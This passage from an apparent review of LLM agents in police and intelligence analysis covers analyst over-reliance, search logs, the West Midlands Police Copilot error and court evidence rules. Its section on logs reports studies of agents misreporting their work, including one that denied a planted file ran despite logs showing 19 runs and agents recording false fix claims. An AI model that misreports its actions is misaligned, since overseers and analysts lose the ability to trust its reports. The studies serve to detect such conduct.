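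Studies inside intelligence organisations are smaller or address a different question. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) tested an LLM with four air force image analysts and describes the work as a pilot because very few people have the necessary training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 American intelligence analysts, but the training was in spotting AI-generated images. The result is encouraging for training in general but doesn't show whether analysts can spot a bad citation or an incomplete search.

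Checking later may not undo the effect of a wrong summary. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then studied the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the researchers report that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident, and that two safeguards, including active review, protected them only partly. An analyst who reads an agent's summary before the original statements may have the same problem, so reading the original first would be safer for important documents.

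### Whether sources and logs are enough

One argument that checking the evidence an LLM finds is enough is that analysts already treat colleagues this way. If a colleague finds a neighbour's statement that C and D were together on 9 May, the analyst reads the statement and doesn't need to know what made the colleague look for it. The same should hold for an LLM, and a court will want the statement anyway. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Xu, 2026) shows how this could work. Its system gives each item from a phone a fixed identifier and checks the LLM's findings against a knowledge graph, so an investigator can trace each finding to its source. In a case study with 61 apps, the system extracted items with over 95% accuracy.

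Logs can also reveal when an agent misreports its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can check what an agent claims to have done against its own tool records, without knowing what happened inside the model. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted files that a program would load in place of legitimate ones. A planted file ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of them. One agent reported that the file had never run, although independent logs showed it had run 19 times.

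Analysts may rarely read such records, but *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* argues that developers should include the evidence even if users seldom consult it, partly because the people who receive the results will need to verify them. In police work, those people include defence lawyers.

The argument fails if the agent writes the log itself. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten entries in which software agents had recorded their own fixes, and found that 40% of the claims about code were false. The sample is tiny, but one false entry is enough to show that an agent's own log is not an independent record. The software that runs the searches has to write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

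Even an independent log may not show what the model used. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), eight models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Often a model silently replaced the wrong number with its own. That was helpful here, but the answer then depended on a different number from the one in the log. An agent could also replace a correct date in a custody record with one that seemed more likely. Analysts would catch this by comparing the answer with the record, but not by reading a list of searches.

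Agents can also accept a bad result despite doubting it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results that agents got from web searches, other LLMs and code. Agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem. The doubts were visible only in the reasoning text, which is a good reason to save that text even though it is incomplete. An analyst can follow up on any doubt recorded there, but learns very little from finding none.

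The most serious objection concerns negative answers. When the agent finds nothing, the analyst has only a list of queries that returned no results and must judge whether they were the right ones, which requires knowing what the force records and where. After a few hundred queries, hardly anyone would make that judgement properly.

Developers could make that judgement easier by giving the LLM only a small set of fixed search functions, like Pan's, so that each log entry includes the search's limits, such as "path search, up to three links, phone records from March". The LLM might still pick the wrong function or skip a database. An organisation could measure how often this happens by testing the agent on closed cases whose connections it already knows. It would ask about each case several times, in different words, and count the connections the agent misses.

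## Records of real use: query logs, reported errors and court rules

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the case and usually knows the right answer. Records from ordinary work are messier, but they show what people do outside a study. Few such records are public. The most detailed are a log of queries from a cybersecurity firm and the official inquiries into an error at West Midlands Police.

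### Ten months of questions to GPT-4

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch computer networks for attacks and decide which alerts are serious. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 of these analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts all worked for eSentire, a firm that monitors its customers' networks around the clock, and had volunteered to try the model in their daily work.

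About 31% of the queries concerned commands. Typically, an analyst pasted in a line of code from an alert and asked what it did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and they came from seven people.

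Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. That may be true, but these analysts had other reasons not to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It could not search the internet or the firm's own systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. A model given one command and little context has too little information to judge well whether an attack is under way, and the analysts probably knew this.

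GPT-4's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour without being asked, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still receive the model's judgement of it. The 4% figure describes how analysts phrased their questions, and they may have relied on the model's judgement far more often than that.

The study cannot settle this, because the researchers did not grade GPT-4's answers or follow what happened to the alerts. Use also varied widely, with one analyst sending about 600 queries and 34 of the 45 using the model lightly. The two most common tasks were still the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

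A few cases hint at why some analysts stopped using the model. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after GPT-4 refused a request. A third repeatedly asked the model which version it was, then stopped using it. Two others met apparent errors but kept using it for months. Singh and colleagues did not interview any of them, so these reasons are guesses.

A log also contains only the questions people thought to ask, so it can't show that analysts needed to know about a limit they did not suspect, as happened in the Pan experiment.

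An analyst at eSentire can check GPT-4's explanation of a command against a manual or run the command on an isolated machine, because the command has a documented meaning and is already on the screen. But a criminal intelligence analyst who asks whether C knows D can't see the records that the agent failed to search. GPT-4 had no records to search at eSentire, so it could not give a false "No link found", and the log contains no evidence about how analysts would respond to one.

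Other security staff worry more about over-reliance than the eSentire log suggests. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and Horstmann, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners who had used LLMs. The practitioners blamed the limitations they saw more on unprepared organisations and the human factors behind over-reliance than on the models. They were still keen to adopt LLMs, and said competition left them little choice.

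The two findings are compatible, because an analyst can ask for an explanation and then accept it without checking. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to see what analysts do with the answers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* comes closer to this, because its researchers worked as analysts inside a security operations centre while they built an LLM agent and put it into use there. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* announces that a follow-up to the eSentire research will compare two years of logs with the analysts' own accounts.

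### The football match that never took place

In November 2025 Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police recommended a ban on visiting fans, and on 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of public events, agreed. The police then gave the group a written report for its review of the decision. According to the report, Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never happened; West Ham played Olympiacos that day.

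The error came from Microsoft Copilot. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, told MPs in a letter that the force's intelligence manager had used it to research the last time Maccabi played in the UK. Readers can trace the error through his letter and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the results to the silver commander, who is planning the operation |
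| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs senior officers on the match |
| 16 October | The Safety Advisory Group decides to exclude Maccabi fans |
| 24 October | The group considers the written report, which includes the match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
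| 9 January | Guildford learns that the intelligence manager used Copilot |
| 12 January | Guildford corrects his evidence in a letter to the committee |

The policing minister, Jones (2025), had already asked the force where its intelligence came from, and received a reply dated 28 November. The chief constable took another six weeks to identify Copilot as the source of one sentence. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, but found that others in the force had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January. If the report had named the source of each statement, he could have answered the question on the first day.

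### What would have exposed the error

Requiring a link to a match report or fixture list would have exposed the error, because nobody could have found one. Copilot can list the web pages behind an answer, but Guildford's letter does not reproduce the question or the reply, so it is unclear whether Copilot cited anything or whether the intelligence manager opened it. A citation alone would have offered little reassurance, since LLMs often cite pages that don't support their claims.

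Before it admitted using Copilot, the force said its staff had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" it, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Staff should also have found it odd that the search returned nothing for a recent match in England when an answer gave the opponent, competition and date. The report left out the failed search, so anyone who later read only the answer could not have noticed the conflict.

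Other staff might have caught the mistake if they had seen the material. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the report's information had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. Grading the source and its information, as police normally do, would at least have required somebody to decide what kind of source Copilot was.

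### How much the AI contributed

The imaginary match probably contributed little to the ban. The group made its original decision on 16 October, before it received the written report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the earlier briefings to the group and found no mention of the match, although he thought the commanders would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

More troubling, the committee reported in February 2026 that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. There was serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax there in November 2024, and the police assessment of it was the "tipping point" for the ban. On 10 October, six days before the decision, a senior officer had sent the advisory group a letter containing questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. The letter said that people "were thrown into the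 river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities.

The committee does not specify which claims in the letter came from Copilot. The later written report went further and blamed Maccabi fans for throwing innocent people into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. West Midlands Police had reviewed official Dutch reports that confirmed this, so the force already had the evidence to correct the claim, but nobody had matched the claim to its source.

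People made some of the other errors without AI. The written report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the force's own notes gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. Guildford called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". An officer had also disposed of his handwritten notes of the meeting with Dutch police after turning them into an email, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

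Cooke blamed confirmation bias for the way the force assessed Maccabi fans, and the committee agreed. This fits the data-frame theory, since people are less likely to check a false claim that suits an explanation they already hold. An agent makes such claims easier to obtain, especially if the question already assumes that the fans caused the trouble. The published documents don't show how the intelligence manager worded the queries, though.

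The case is good evidence that one unsourced answer can pass through several layers of senior police without anyone checking it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. This error came to light because MPs, inspectors and journalists examined a controversial decision line by line, and few intelligence reports are examined that closely. Copilot was also a general office tool, so its mistakes are weak evidence about the error rate of an agent that searches police records.

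The consequences for the people involved are still unsettled. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. These are allegations, and the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The second part of the allegation matters to any analyst who uses an agent, because it implies that the person who ran the search would be partly responsible for where the answer is used.

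### The strike on a school in Minab

AI may have played a part in a much graver case, but its lessons for analysts are uncertain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had recommended the site.

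Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were to blame for the strike on an Iranian school (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

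Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Nobody has shown publicly that an analyst asked a conversational agent about the school, so the strike is not yet evidence about such agents. If the press accounts are right, the crucial missing fact was the age of the imagery. Three of the four analysts in the scenario-based interviews wanted similar information about an agent's data.

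### What police and intelligence bodies disclose

West Midlands Police had not authorised the Copilot search. MPs heard in a Commons debate in February 2026 that the force was still considering whether to use AI when the search took place (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (Police Oracle, 2026) reported that officers' use of Copilot remained suspended.

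Suspending the tool prevents a repeat of the same search, at least on official accounts, but it would not have stopped the officer who assumed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 police. An older rule, that each statement in an intelligence report needs a source somebody else can check, would have caught both errors.

Police use of AI is growing. Katz (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, confirmed in the letter *Crime and Policing Bill* that several forces already used AI tools to support frontline policing. The letter drew on a government White Paper from the month before. According to *Police.AI and the future of policing technology*, by the technology supplier Sopra Steria, the White Paper also proposed a national centre, Police.AI, to speed up responsible adoption of AI across the 43 forces in England and Wales.

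An analyst can learn from such announcements that tools exist, but needs much more detail to judge an answer. Intelligence agencies publish even less about their assistants, so outsiders cannot check what caveats appear on the screen. Police forces could disclose more without endangering an investigation. For instance, they could publish a screenshot with invented data and report the proportion of known links the assistant missed in testing.

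### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

Most of what an agent produces will never be used as evidence. If the agent leads an analyst to a neighbour's statement, the prosecution can call the neighbour as a witness. Difficulty arises when a lawyer wants to rely on the agent's own conclusion, such as that C and D are linked, or that no link exists.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the standard for expert witnesses. A party could try to avoid it by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The Judicial Conference, which oversees the drafting of federal court rules, published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to prevent this. Under the proposal, a machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if an expert giving the same conclusion would. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

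Rule 707 is not in force. The public could comment on it until February 2026. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must then approve it, and Congress has time to block it, so on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. Courts can apply existing rules to AI evidence, including one on showing that a process produces accurate results.

The table applies the four requirements of Rule 702 to an agent that found no link between C and D.

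| Requirement | What a judge might want to know |
|---|---|
| The evidence helps to decide a fact in the case | Whether a missing link in police records says anything about whether C and D worked together |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Whether the database held phone records for the relevant months |
| The methods are reliable | How far the search went, and how often the agent misses known links |
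| The methods were applied reliably to this case | Whether the agent searched for the right D and the right dates |

An analyst with only the answer and a fluent explanation could perhaps deal with the first of these, but not the others. Critics of Rule 707 fear that it would encourage lawyers to present machine output without an expert, leaving the other side nobody to cross-examine. Even if a judge found the agent's method reliable in general, the defence would still want to ask somebody why the agent skipped a particular database.

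### Records and evidence in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In 1999 Parliament removed a requirement to prove that the computer was working properly. The presumption became notorious after prosecutors used faulty data from the Post Office's Horizon system to convict innocent sub-postmasters, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

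The presumption is especially unhelpful for conversational agents. Pan was working properly when it stopped after three links, because its developers had built it to do that. An LLM can invent a football match without any fault in the computer. In both cases, the court needs to know what the system was designed to do and how often its answers are wrong.

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 offers more protection. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. For example, if an agent accurately repeats an officer's database entry naming D as a phone's owner, the prosecution would have to trace the agent's answer back to that entry and prove that the entry was right.

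Long before a trial, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 also requires police investigators to follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. Investigators must record relevant information, which the code explicitly says includes negative information. They may therefore have to record a "no link found" result and perhaps disclose it to the defence. If that result led investigators away from D, C's lawyers may want to know how thorough the search was.

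AI-specific guidance is more general. The National Police Chiefs' Council's AI Covenant is a set of principles that commits forces to transparent, explainable and accountable use of AI. A force still has to turn these principles into instructions about what an analyst should save. To give a court the reproducible steps that one interviewed analyst wanted, the force needs to keep the original question, the answer, the log of searches and the records they returned.

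It also needs to record which model gave the answer, since suppliers update their models and withdraw old ones. The eSentire analyst who kept asking GPT-4 for its version was right to want it, but LLMs can be mistaken about their own version, so the surrounding software should record it automatically.
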